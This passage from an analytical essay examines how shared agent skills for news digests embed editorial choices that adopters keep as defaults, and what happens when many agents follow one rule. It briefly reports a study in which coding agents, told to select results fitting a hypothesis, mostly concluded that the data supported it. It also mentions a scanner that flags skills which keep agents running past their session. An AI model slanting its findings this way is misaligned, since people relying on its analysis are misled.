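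Wu and colleagues consider research on prompts stored in software projects the closest precedent for their own study. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Imani and colleagues (2025) studied 1,262 changes to prompts in 243 repositories. Developers mostly added to prompts or modified them, and mentioned only 21.9% of the changes in commit messages. Developers also tend to add to the skills they write for their own projects, where Gao and colleagues counted about six additions for every removal. As rules accumulate, a later reader can't easily tell which ones the author still believes in.

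*Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri and colleagues, 2025) examined 24,800 prompts from 92 repositories. It found considerable duplication within and between projects, as well as inconsistent formatting and frequent spelling mistakes. People were therefore already copying written instructions freely and keeping poor records of the changes. Skills make copying at scale easier because every skill has the same main file name and the same header, which both people and agents can search for.

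### Mistakes that raise no error

Skills differ from code in how people discover that something is wrong. If a snippet calls a function that no longer exists, the program stops and usually reports the line. The developer then has a reason to look for a newer version, and may tell the person who posted the old one. In the survey by Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 65% of the 201 Stack Overflow contributors who replied had been told that their code was outdated. A fifth of those rarely or never fixed it, but they knew about the problem.

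Destefanis and colleagues note that unclear instructions in a skill may lead an agent to do a job wrongly or incompletely without an explicit error. Gao and colleagues add that a person who reads an outdated manual can spot the discrepancy and work around it, while an agent may act on the text as written. Even so, a technical mistake in a skill often becomes apparent eventually, for instance when a file fails to open or a total comes out wrong.

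An editorial judgment embedded in a skill is hard to notice, because a news digest that puts the police account first looks as good as any other. Nothing prompts a stranger who copied the skill to look for a newer version or write to the journalist who made it, so the journalist hears no complaints.

Some problems with copied code are easy to miss. Insecure code can run for years before anyone exploits it, and a program works just as well without the attribution that a licence requires. Missing attribution is probably the closer parallel to an embedded judgment, since someone has to look for either one to find it. The developers whom Baltes and Diehl studied seldom looked, even though the licence specified what to look for. The stranger has no equivalent rule for judging whether a ranking of sources needs to change.

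## Why adopters keep the choices they are given

A skill is a text file, so an adopter can change any line of it, but Gao and colleagues found that most adopters leave the text almost as it was. Economists and psychologists have studied a similar habit for decades. People tend to end up with an option more often when it is the default, the one that takes effect if nobody chooses otherwise, than when they have to ask for it.

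The journalist's ranking of sources works like a default. It shapes the stranger's digest until the stranger edits the file or tells the agent to do something else.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three usual explanations for why people keep defaults. First, keeping the default takes less effort than comparing the alternatives and switching. Second, people see the default as an implied endorsement, assuming that whoever set it thinks it is good for them. Third, people use the default as a reference point for judging the alternatives, and a loss bothers them more than an equal gain pleases them.

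These explanations are about people who face a choice and lean towards one option. The stranger may not know there was a choice about sources, so the research may not apply.

### Savings plans

The best-known evidence comes from a large American health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, employees who wanted to join its retirement plan had to sign up, decide how much of their pay to save and pick funds. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a cautious investment with low returns. They could change the rate or the fund, or leave the plan.

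Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared these employees with people hired in the year before the change, measuring each group after 3 to 15 months of employment. In the automatically enrolled group, 86% were in the plan, compared with 37% of the earlier group. The earlier group had been eligible for only three months, but a year later still only 49% were in the plan.

About 61% of the new employees also kept both the default savings rate of 3% and the default fund, a combination that about 1% of longer-serving employees had chosen for themselves. So the new employees can't have kept the default simply because it matched what they wanted.

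It also changed the behaviour of people who would have joined anyway. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees saved 3% but would otherwise have joined at a different rate. Participants' average contribution fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. The average across all employees, including those who saved nothing, rose only from about 2.7% to 3.8%, much less than the jump in participation suggests.

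There is some support here for each explanation. Over the first 15 months, the share of participants who still had both the default rate and the default fund fell from 92% to 57%, which suggests that people put off a complicated decision and gradually got round to it. Among employees who had changed some part of the default, 30% still had all their money in the default money market fund, compared with about 6% of earlier employees. Madrian and Shea think the default may have served as a starting point from which people adjusted too little.

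The best evidence for endorsement comes from longer-serving employees, whom the company never enrolled automatically. Those who joined the plan after the change still had to pick a fund themselves, but they were much more likely to pick the default money market fund than colleagues who had joined before the change. They seem to have taken the default as the company's advice.

Later work found that the long-run effect on savings is smaller than the early results implied. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early studies in effect did, gives an average gain of 2.6% of income. Accounting for what happened later reduces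 the gain to 0.6%.

Part of the gap comes from the American pension system, where people who leave a job often cash out their savings or forfeit their employer's contributions. The other causes are more relevant to skills. Employees without the default raised their savings over time and closed much of the gap. Many employees also rejected the automatic increases. In 21 plans, only 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Acceptance was higher among customers of the investment company Vanguard, at about 63% after a year, perhaps because they were less likely to notice the date of each increase.

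A savings default weakens as people get occasions to reconsider it, such as when a contribution increase visibly reduces their pay. The ranking of sources in the stranger's digest has no such effect on pay to prompt reconsideration, so I would be surprised if its influence wore off at the same rate.

### Organ donation

In their 2003 *Science* article *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein tried to keep effort from affecting the comparison. They asked people to imagine that they had moved to a new American state and to confirm or change their default organ donor status, which took one mouse click. According to Coglode's *We tend to accept the option pre-chosen for us*, 161 people took part. Of those who started as non-donors, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% of those who started as donors.

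Another group had no default and had to choose. Its answers didn't differ significantly from those of the people who started as donors. This suggests that most people were willing to donate, and that the non-donor default reduced how many agreed to, while the donor default had little effect.

The article is more famous for a graph of European countries. The share of registered donors is often in the tens of per cent or lower in countries where people have to sign up, and mostly in the high nineties in countries that presume consent. Collins complains in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?* that even eminent psychologists misread this graph. One popular account describes it as showing how many people are "willing to donate their organs". But in a country with presumed consent, the figure counts everyone who hasn't objected, including people who have never heard of the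 law.

It also doesn't count transplants, and in most countries the family can still refuse donation. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of the later evidence, concludes that presumed consent probably helps but is one factor among many, and stresses investment in the health services that procure and transplant organs.

The same misreading is possible with skills. If a thousand people have installed the digest skill and left its ranking alone, the journalist knows only that a thousand adopters haven't objected. To find out how many agree with the ranking, the journalist could offer no default, as in one group of the experiment, and see what people pick when they have to choose.

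### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons between people who had to opt in and people who had to opt out, with 73,675 participants in all. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations, a large effect for this kind of research. For yes-or-no choices, the shift was about 27 percentage points.

The effect varied widely around the average. The default had a significant positive effect in 46 of the comparisons, no significant effect in ten, and a significant negative effect in two. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation, so the defaults did differ in strength. They worked better for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices.

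The researchers also had two coders rate how strongly each of the three explanations would apply, given each study's design. Defaults had larger effects when they implied an endorsement or felt like the status quo. Effort made no significant difference. It could still matter, because the studies rarely varied it, and outside the laboratory it can vary a lot. Chile, for instance, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, but then required a notarised statement.

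Time to think may matter as well. *The Limits of Defaults* reports experiments in which defaults had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had more time.

Journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, so averages of published studies can be too high. This is a serious problem for research on nudges, which are small changes to how choices are presented. A 2022 analysis of 447 nudge effects found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for missing studies and got 0.04. For interventions that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43. Maier and colleagues call the evidence for that category undecided.

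DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem by obtaining all 126 trials, with 23 million people, that two large American nudge units had run. Nudges in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the near-zero corrected average depends on the assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91% of the observed effects were positive, that assumption implies many unpublished negative results. Those results may exist, but the same data would also arise if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired.

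The evidence for defaults is probably stronger than the evidence for most nudges. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies and found signs that the missing ones had larger effects, though they advise caution because such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. The savings results come from the payroll records of whole companies, so they don't depend on which small experiments a journal chose to publish. Still, the 27 points can't be applied to a ranking of news sources, because effects vary so much that the effect of a particular default has to be measured.

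### Settings that nobody changes

Software defaults are a closer comparison for skills than pension defaults are. Columbia Business School gives the example of a user who clicks "next" through a quick installation and so accepts a series of defaults they may never look at.

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, obtained the settings of every customer using one version of a commercial data storage system, many thousands of customers. The system had 412 settings, all documented in the manual. No customer had changed 96 of them, and fewer than 1% of customers had changed each of 223, or 54%. Only 25 settings had been changed by more than half of the customers. The researchers found a similar pattern in smaller samples from two widely used open-source programs, the web server Apache and the database MySQL.

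Good defaults would also produce this pattern, and they surely explain it for many of the settings. To see what happened when a default was wrong, Xu and colleagues examined several hundred configuration errors for which the user's settings were on record. Depending on the program, between 17.5% and 53.3% of these errors came from keeping a default when the user's system needed a different setting. For example, the data-processing program Hadoop stored files by default in a folder that the computer emptied when it restarted, and a user who hadn't changed this lost data on a dozen machines.

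The users in this study were mostly professional administrators, whose job includes reading manuals. They more often changed settings with a visible effect, such as turning on backups, than settings that controlled the program's internal workings. Offering more settings didn't help much either. In a discussion that the researchers quote, Hadoop's developers couldn't decide on a good value for one parameter and concluded "how about making it configurable?" A search of the mailing lists found no one who had used the setting.

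Two other cases show defaults settling questions on which the results of research depend. Scikit-learn is a popular free library for machine learning. One of its tools fits a logistic regression, a standard model of how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on other quantities. Textbooks usually teach a version that picks the coefficients *w* under which the observed data are most likely. Unless told otherwise, scikit-learn adds a penalty for large coefficients, known as regularisation, and minimises

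½ Σ*w*² + *C* × (the model's total error on the data), with *C* = 1.

The penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero by an amount that depends on the units of the variables. Suppose a researcher studies how height affects the risk of an injury. A coefficient of 0.02 per centimetre describes the same relationship as 2 per metre, but the penalty is 0.0002 in the first case and 2 in the second, ten thousand times as much. A researcher who records height in metres may therefore report a weaker effect than a colleague who records the same patients' heights in centimetres.

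This default is defensible because penalised models often predict new cases better, and without a penalty the calculation can fail when one quantity separates the outcomes perfectly. But it suits prediction better than interpretation of the coefficients. R, the language many statisticians use, has no penalty in its standard function for the same model. Informed people chose differently, and a user who types the command without arguments gets one of those choices without any notice.

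Microsoft Excel's default is harder to defend, at least for geneticists. Excel converts date-like text into dates, so the gene SEPT2 becomes 2 September and MARCH1 becomes 1 March. Biologists warned about this in 2004. In 2016, Mark Ziemann, Yotam Eren and Assam El-Osta checked the spreadsheets published with papers in leading genomics journals and found such errors in about a fifth of the papers that included gene lists. When Ziemann and other colleagues repeated the check in 2021 with more journals and newer papers, the share was about 31%.

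By 2020, the committee that names human genes had renamed 27 of them because Excel was converting their symbols to dates. SEPT2, for example, is now SEPTIN2. In 2023, Microsoft added a setting that turns the conversion off, but the conversion stays on until the user finds and changes that setting.

These errors happened mostly because people didn't notice a few altered cells among thousands of rows. Effort explains some of them, because before 2023 people had to format the cells as text in advance. Agreement with the default can't explain them, since no geneticist wants a gene to become a date, and neither can any feeling that Microsoft recommends it. Excel's conversion is a better guide than the savings plan to how people miss the choices in the digest skill. But a digest contains nothing as obviously wrong as "2-Sep" in a list of genes.

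### Inertia or not knowing

An adopter can change the ranking in seconds by moving one line of SKILL.md above another, or even faster by telling the agent "prefer eyewitness video to police statements". It is harder to find the ranking, which in FMouse's skill is in a second file, and to decide what would be better. An adopter who has done both and still leaves the file alone is showing ordinary inertia, like the employees who meant to pick another fund next month.

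The endorsement explanation fits adopters who have some idea of what they are getting. The stranger may have picked the skill because a journalist wrote it, and may trust all its rules for the same reason. The longer-serving employees who copied the company's cautious fund show how such trust can be misplaced. A skill's author may have chosen a ranking to suit one city's news, or for no particular reason, and adopters may still take it for professional advice.

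The reference-point explanation fits least well. People have to know what they have now to feel that switching would be a loss, and someone who has never seen the ranking can't be attached to it. They might become attached to its results, since a different order could look odd after a month of digests that lead with official statements. That is a guess, and I know of no test of it on skills.

Not knowing about a choice differs from all three. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* describes configuration as an interface that asks users questions about how a system should operate. Someone who keeps a default there has at least had the chance to see the question. Someone who installs a skill from a registry runs one command and isn't asked about sources. *An HCI View of Configuration Problems* (2016) criticises plain-text configuration files because they assume that the reader understands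 every setting. That criticism mostly doesn't apply to skills, since a rule such as "official documents count as strong evidence" is ordinary English. An adopter could easily understand the rule but has no particular reason to open the file.

Many adopters choose this ignorance. They install a digest skill so that they don't have to think about the news in detail, just as newspaper readers leave the front page to an editor, and reading 500 lines of instructions would defeat the purpose. But newspaper readers know that an editor chose the front page and can switch to a paper with different priorities, while an adopter may believe that the agent simply looked up the news.

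Researchers have measured what adopters do with the files. Gao and colleagues, for example, found a revised recommendation or prohibition in about 8% of reused software skills. We can only infer that adopters of news skills behave the same way, and any claim about adopters' reasons is also an inference. The figures come from public repositories, which don't record whether anyone read a skill before copying it, agreed with it or meant to change it later.

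The 8% could have very different explanations. Let *k* be the share of adopters who know that a rule exists, *d* the share of those who would prefer another rule, and *c* the share of those who change it. The share of adopters who change the rule is *k* × *d* × *c*. Each row below uses invented values that give 8%.

| Main reason for keeping the rule | Know of it (*k*) | Would prefer another (*d*) | Then change it (*c*) | Change it now | Would change it if everyone knew |
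| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not knowing | 10% | 80% | 100% | 8% | 80% |
| Agreement | 100% | 8% | 100% | 8% | 8% |
| Inertia | 100% | 80% | 10% | 8% | 8% |

The last column assumes that people who learn of the rule would react like those who already knew about it. The table would count endorsement as agreement, because adopters who take the ranking as expert advice no longer prefer another one.

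Adopters probably keep the ranking for different reasons, and what would help depends on how common each reason is. Telling people about the ranking, as in experiments on disclosing defaults, makes a large difference only if many of them didn't know about it and would have minded. Adopters who know about the ranking and disagree with it but never get round to changing it need an easier way to do so. Those who have read it and agree with it don't need anything, but a count of unedited files doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

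## What changes when many agents share one skill

When one newsroom names a person it should have left out, other newsrooms covering the story have often decided differently. Agents that share a skill may all make the same mistake, because most adopters keep the skill's rules. A bad rule on naming in a popular skill could put the same name in thousands of digests on the same morning. Journalism skills still reach only hundreds of adopters, so for news this is mostly a future concern.

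### The same average, a wider spread

Suppose 1,000 agents each write a daily digest of local news, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly naming a person. (The numbers are invented.) On average, 50 digests a day will contain the mistake, whether or not the agents err together, but the number on a given day can be close to that average or very far from it.

Let *n* be the number of agents, *p* the chance of an error, and *r* the correlation between any two agents' errors, from 0 if they err independently to 1 if they always err together. The variance of the number of errors is

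*n p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*n* − 1) *r*].

Each agent adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, plus *r* times that amount for each of the other *n* − 1 agents. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the total variance.

| Correlation | Standard deviation | A typical run of days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | Nearly always between 30 and 70 errors |
| 0.1 | 69 | Often only a few errors, sometimes more than 100 |
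| 1 | 218 | No errors on 19 days out of 20, and 1,000 on the other |

A correlation of 0.1 makes the spread in the number of errors ten times as wide, because 1,000 agents form almost half a million pairs. Sharing a skill won't raise the correlation to 1, since Ying and colleagues found that agents open the file in only about half of runs. If each agent follows the shared rule half the time and otherwise errs independently at the same rate, the correlation is 0.25 (the chance that two agents both follow the rule) and the standard deviation is about 109.

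A shared rule concentrates errors on fewer people, which isn't always worse than spreading them out. Suppose a different suspect is in the news on each of twenty days. If the agents err independently, each suspect is named in about 50 digests. If they all follow one rule, on average one suspect is named in 1,000 digests and the other nineteen in none. When the damage comes from a single employer seeing the name, 50 digests may hurt someone nearly as much as 1,000, so the shared rule harms fewer people. The shared rule is worse when people can tolerate a few strangers knowing but not the whole town.

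In finance, the wide spread costs money because someone has to hold reserves against the worst days. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates the reserve needed to cover losses from AI agents. The estimated reserve is $2,245 for a single agent, $153 per agent for a fleet of 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent if all 256 run on one model.

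### How alike agents are already

Deleting the shared skill wouldn't make the agents independent, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

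Programmers have long hoped to cancel out such errors by running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five versions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the errors had been independent. When one model wrote all five versions, the share fell below 30%.

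The evidence on open-ended writing is more contested. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to 25 models and found that different models' answers were 71% to 82% similar on average. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same prompt will be somewhat alike. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% were more than 80% similar. Pairs in the original study exceeded 80% two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains, but without human answers for comparison nobody could say how unusual it was. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes human answers and reports that the effect is widespread across 13 languages.

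The experiment closest to a shared skill gave many runs of an agent the same instruction. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with 20 runs each on the same data. With no instruction about which results to select, Claude Code's runs used methods about as varied as those of human research teams, and 2 of the 20 concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. This time, 18 of Claude Code's 20 runs concluded that the data supported it, though the estimates had barely changed. With Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5.

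So one sentence can align many runs of an agent that would otherwise differ, but its effect depends on the model. The sentence also encouraged bias in the result, and most editorial rules are milder. Telling the agents that they were researchers who opposed immigration had no clear effect on their conclusions.

### A better ranking that leads to worse choices

A shared procedure can do harm even if it is more accurate than anyone's private judgment. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm.

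In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking that is the same for every firm that uses it.

If both firms use the shared ranking, whoever goes second gets that ranking's second choice. A firm with its own ranking would get its own first choice, unless the other firm had already hired that person. When the two rankings are equally accurate, the second firm's average gain from judging for itself is

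E[(*π*₁ − *π*₂) × 1(*π*₁ ≠ *σ*₁)].

Here *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the true values of its first and second choices, *σ*₁ is the value of the person the other firm hired, and the last factor is 1 if the firms disagree about the best candidate and 0 if they agree. The gain is positive as long as, when the firms disagree, first choices are better on average than second choices.

The proof also requires that the second firm do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate, because more good candidates are left. Under these two conditions, there is always some shared ranking, more accurate than the private ones, that each firm should use whatever the other does. Yet the two firms would hire better people if both judged for themselves.

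The losses in their examples are small. In one, the quality of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, it falls from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm. Under one common model of ranking errors there is no loss, and if the shared ranking is much more accurate, the firms do better by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which analyses a related hiring market, also finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

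The result concerns firms that can't both hire the same person, so it doesn't carry over directly to digests, which can open with the same story. It fits reporters better. If three reporters use one skill to pick leads from a council agenda, they may all chase the same lead, and the third adds little.

A related problem with digests is that everyone can miss the same thing. Suppose ten neighbours each get a digest with a 30% chance of omitting the water contract. If the omissions are independent, the chance that all ten miss the story is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, and any neighbour who saw it could tell the others. If all ten digests follow one rule, the chance that everyone misses it is 30%.

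### The same people and the same sources

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how often every system fails the same people. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. For example, if three systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are unrelated, all three would fail 0.1% of people. If all three actually fail 2%, the ratio is 20.

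In their experiments, systems trained on the same data generally had higher ratios than systems trained on separate samples, though their error rates were almost identical. Checking each system's accuracy would therefore have missed the difference. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for group bias could miss it too. Building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects, and in the image tests, the systems trained from scratch overlapped most.

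Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that sharing an algorithm doesn't leave more people without work. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof.) If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people go without work however the firms choose. They concede that this depends on the fixed number of jobs. Every film festival could give its best-actor award to the same person, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without one.

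Being named in the news is more like the film awards, because there is no limit on places. Every digest can name the same 19-year-old, or favour the police account over the same bystander's. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit this kind of uniformity in awards, since viewers would stop watching ceremonies that always chose the same winners. That pressure is probably weaker for private digests, because few readers compare theirs with other people's.

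Agents from different companies still cite different sources, even though models largely prefer the same outlets in controlled tests. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) scores how similar the news sites cited by different models are, with 1 meaning identical patterns. Models from the same company cited very similar sites, but OpenAI's models averaged below 0.33 against Google's and Perplexity's. A skill with a fixed list of outlets could reduce this variety because it works in any company's agent.

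A fixed list also stops people from learning about other sources. If every agent skips a small site with a good court reporter, users won't find out that the reporter is good. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the best objection to monoculture. In their simulations, people who always chose what had worked best so far were more likely to miss the better of two options when they all shared one record than when they were split into separate groups.

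### Three digests, one source

Agreement between digests can also look like evidence. Suppose the stranger gives a 20% chance to a rumour that the mayor took a bribe, and a report of it is four times as likely if the rumour is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability to 50%. Three independent reports would raise it to 94%, because each multiplies the odds by four. But if three digests repeat the same police statement because their shared skill ranks police statements first, the probability should still be 50%.

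Models are poor at making this distinction. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) presented four models with false claims about invented people, attributed to invented outlets. The table gives the share of 80 such claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words | Different words, with a note that they are rewrites |
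| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% | 57% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 36% |

The last two columns matter most for digests, since different agents will usually word the same story differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim when a note identified identical copies as coming from one source, but accepted all of them when the wording varied and nothing revealed the common origin. Text-comparison software is unlikely to help, since the researchers' detector found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the versions a model had reworded.

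In a sample of 200,000 ordinary news articles, at least 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Shared skills could add to this duplication if people publish the digests these skills produce and other agents read them. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) recommends keeping records that connect each text to the material it came from. A skill could help by telling the agent to link every claim to the earliest source it can find.

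### The case for a shared rule

Newsrooms have long shared rules through stylebooks and ethics codes. When the Associated Press stopped naming suspects in brief stories about minor crimes, one decision kept those names out of every paper that ran the stories. If each editor had decided alone, whether a shoplifter's name stayed online would have depended on who was working that night. A shared skill can likewise get 1,000 agents to treat people in the same position the same way, which they can't do if each agent improvises separately.

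Sharing a rule may also reduce mistakes if the rule is better than what the agents would otherwise use. If a carefully written rule cut the chance of wrongly naming someone from 5% to 2%, the expected number of mistakes across 1,000 agents would fall from 50 to 20, even if the agents all made their mistakes at the same time. In the hiring simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best people when they used the newest models, which were individually more accurate than randomly chosen models, although their errors were more correlated. Firms did worst when they all used one model picked at random.

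Decisions made without a shared skill are also less independent than critics tend to assume. Hedden and Raghavan point out that hiring managers share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates. Editors likewise read each other's papers and went to similar journalism schools. Some variety is not worth keeping. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that the Chinese search service Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to sites owned by Baidu, while Doubao gave 25.9% to sites owned by ByteDance. A shared rule against favouring a company's own sites would make the two services more alike and serve readers better.

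A fault is easier to find and fix when it has one cause. If 1,000 digests name the wrong person because of one line in one file, somebody can trace the mistake and rewrite that line, whereas 50 unrelated slips have no single line to rewrite. But the correction has to reach the agents, and only about a fifth of copied skills pick up later edits to their source. At that rate, about 790 of the 1,000 agents would keep making the same mistake. Having one cause helps much more when the skill updates automatically, as it does when colleagues share one inside Claude.

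A shared procedure can keep some of the benefits of diversity if it combines many people's judgments. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. A shared ranking that averaged all the firms' private estimates produced the best hires. Separate rankings came close behind, and an ordinary shared ranking was further back. However, their simulation gives each candidate a true value, and averaging brings the estimates closer to it. Editors deciding whether a water contract matters more than a film star's arrest have no such value to estimate. Averaging ten editors' opinions would produce a compromise, and any one of the ten opinions would serve some readers better.

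### Which judgments to share

Sharing a rule makes most sense when nearly all editors would accept it and someone is likely to notice if it fails. A rule against naming minors or victims of sexual assault is a good candidate, because even one agent that improvises can do lasting harm.

The choice of lead story is nearly the opposite case. Informed readers disagree about it, nobody complains about a bad choice, and the residents of a town together learn more when their digests differ. An author who wants a widely used skill to allow for these differences could have the agent ask each adopter what matters to them.

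Some rules about sources are safer to share than others. Agents can safely share a requirement to trace a claim to its origin, which makes false corroboration less likely. A shared list of trusted outlets makes false corroboration more likely, so anyone who compares two digests needs to know whether both used the same list.

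## Stating a skill's choices before it is installed

An adopter can't object to the journalist's ranking of sources without knowing it exists. The journalist could help by shipping the skill with a declaration of choices, a short statement of the judgments built into it and how to change them.

The standard has no field for a skill's choices, so an author who used `metadata` would have to invent a label. Agent Skills allows only one piece of text under each label. If one author writes `source-ranking` and another writes `editorial-policy`, a registry can't easily show the two side by side.

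### A declaration for the news digest

The journalist might write something like this (the details are invented):

| Choice | What the author decided | Where to change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which stories lead | Stories that affect many people, then local politics. Five a day, with celebrity news only on slow days. | `SKILL.md`, "Choosing stories" |
| Whom to name | Adults charged with serious crimes. Never minors, victims of sexual assault or people accused of minor offences. | `SKILL.md`, "Names" |
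| Which sources to believe | Court records, then police statements, then newspaper reports, then bystanders' videos. | `sources.md`, first list |
| What to leave out | Sport, paywalled articles and anything not in English. | `sources.md`, second list |
| Where the author works | At a Chicago daily, covering city hall. The local outlets are all in Chicago. | `sources.md`, third list |
| Upkeep | The author checked the outlets in November 2026 and will check them again in May. | Contact address in `SKILL.md` |

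Another competent editor could disagree with any of the first four entries. An entry such as "uses reliable sources" wouldn't belong there, because nobody sets out to use unreliable ones. The omissions may be the most useful entry, because the stranger can see which five stories are in the digest but can't tell that the agent never looked at the Spanish-language press.

The last entry follows advice from GW OSPO, which recommends naming a maintainer and a review schedule when a skill is published. In its example, the rates in a skill for drawing up research budgets expire, and the agent keeps producing well-formatted budgets under last year's rules, with no indication that they are outdated. A digest that still relies on a closed newspaper has a milder form of the same problem.

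The top of SKILL.md is probably the best place for the declaration for now, because ClawHub prints that file on its install page and the agent reads it too. Many harnesses wouldn't pass the declaration to the model if it were under `metadata`, and a separate file is easy to lose when somebody copies only SKILL.md. With the declaration in SKILL.md, the stranger could ask the agent why the arrest came first and get an answer based on the written rule. The table would take up perhaps 300 of the standard's recommended maximum of 5,000 tokens.

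Wherever the declaration is kept, it can stop matching the instructions. If the journalist reverses the ranking in `sources.md` but forgets to update the table, adopters will have a false description of the skill, which is worse than having none.

### Labels that already exist

Harvard Agentic Science, which runs a shared collection of skills for the university's researchers, already asks for something similar. Each skill has an agent file for Claude and a `description.md` for people. A researcher who wants the paper-reviewer skill is supposed to read the description before asking Claude to download the agent file. Contributors can have Claude write the description, and a maintainer reviews the submission before publishing it.

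The description covers what a skill does and how to use it. Nobody asks contributors what they think makes a paper good, although a paper-reviewing skill depends on their answer. The suggested download command fetches only the agent file, so anyone who later copies the skill from a colleague's project won't get the description.

Security scanners produce another kind of label. Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026), in *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, used a public scanner called Agent Audit, which warns about some lasting effects of installing a skill. For example, it flags a setting that keeps the agent running after the session ends, and instructions that add text to SKILL.md, because that text can change what the agent does in later sessions. A ranking of sources also stays in effect until somebody removes the skill, but it doesn't match any of the risky patterns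 the scanner checks for.

Machine-learning researchers have written labels for longer. A datasheet records how and why somebody assembled a dataset, and a model card records what a model is for and how well it performs, ideally for different groups of people. Both give authors a fixed list of questions, which a declaration could copy. But *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) points out that model cards usually leave out system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. So someone could read the card for the stranger's model and learn nothing about the instructions that a developer or a skill added later.

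An honest label can also be wrong about the behaviour a skill produces. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of C4, a collection of web text for training models. Its creators tried to filter out harmful content, but the filter also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. The paper therefore distinguishes the position of a system's creators, the behaviour they intend, and the behaviour that results. The first four entries in the journalist's table describe intended behaviour, so finding out what the agent actually does requires testing it.

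The entry about Chicago describes the creator. Social scientists often publish positionality statements, in which they explain their relation to the people and subject they study. Ludovico Conti and Peter Seele have proposed an equivalent for AI, in which programmers state their assumptions and political biases for users. According to Murray-Rust and colleagues, the companies that offer finished systems to users seldom explain the overall position that results from all the earlier choices.

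Such a statement could easily include the wrong details. The stranger would learn little about the digest from the journalist's age and voting record, and sharing them could reduce the journalist's privacy. But the job at city hall is worth mentioning because it may explain why local politics ranks so high.

### Where a copy came from, and what changed

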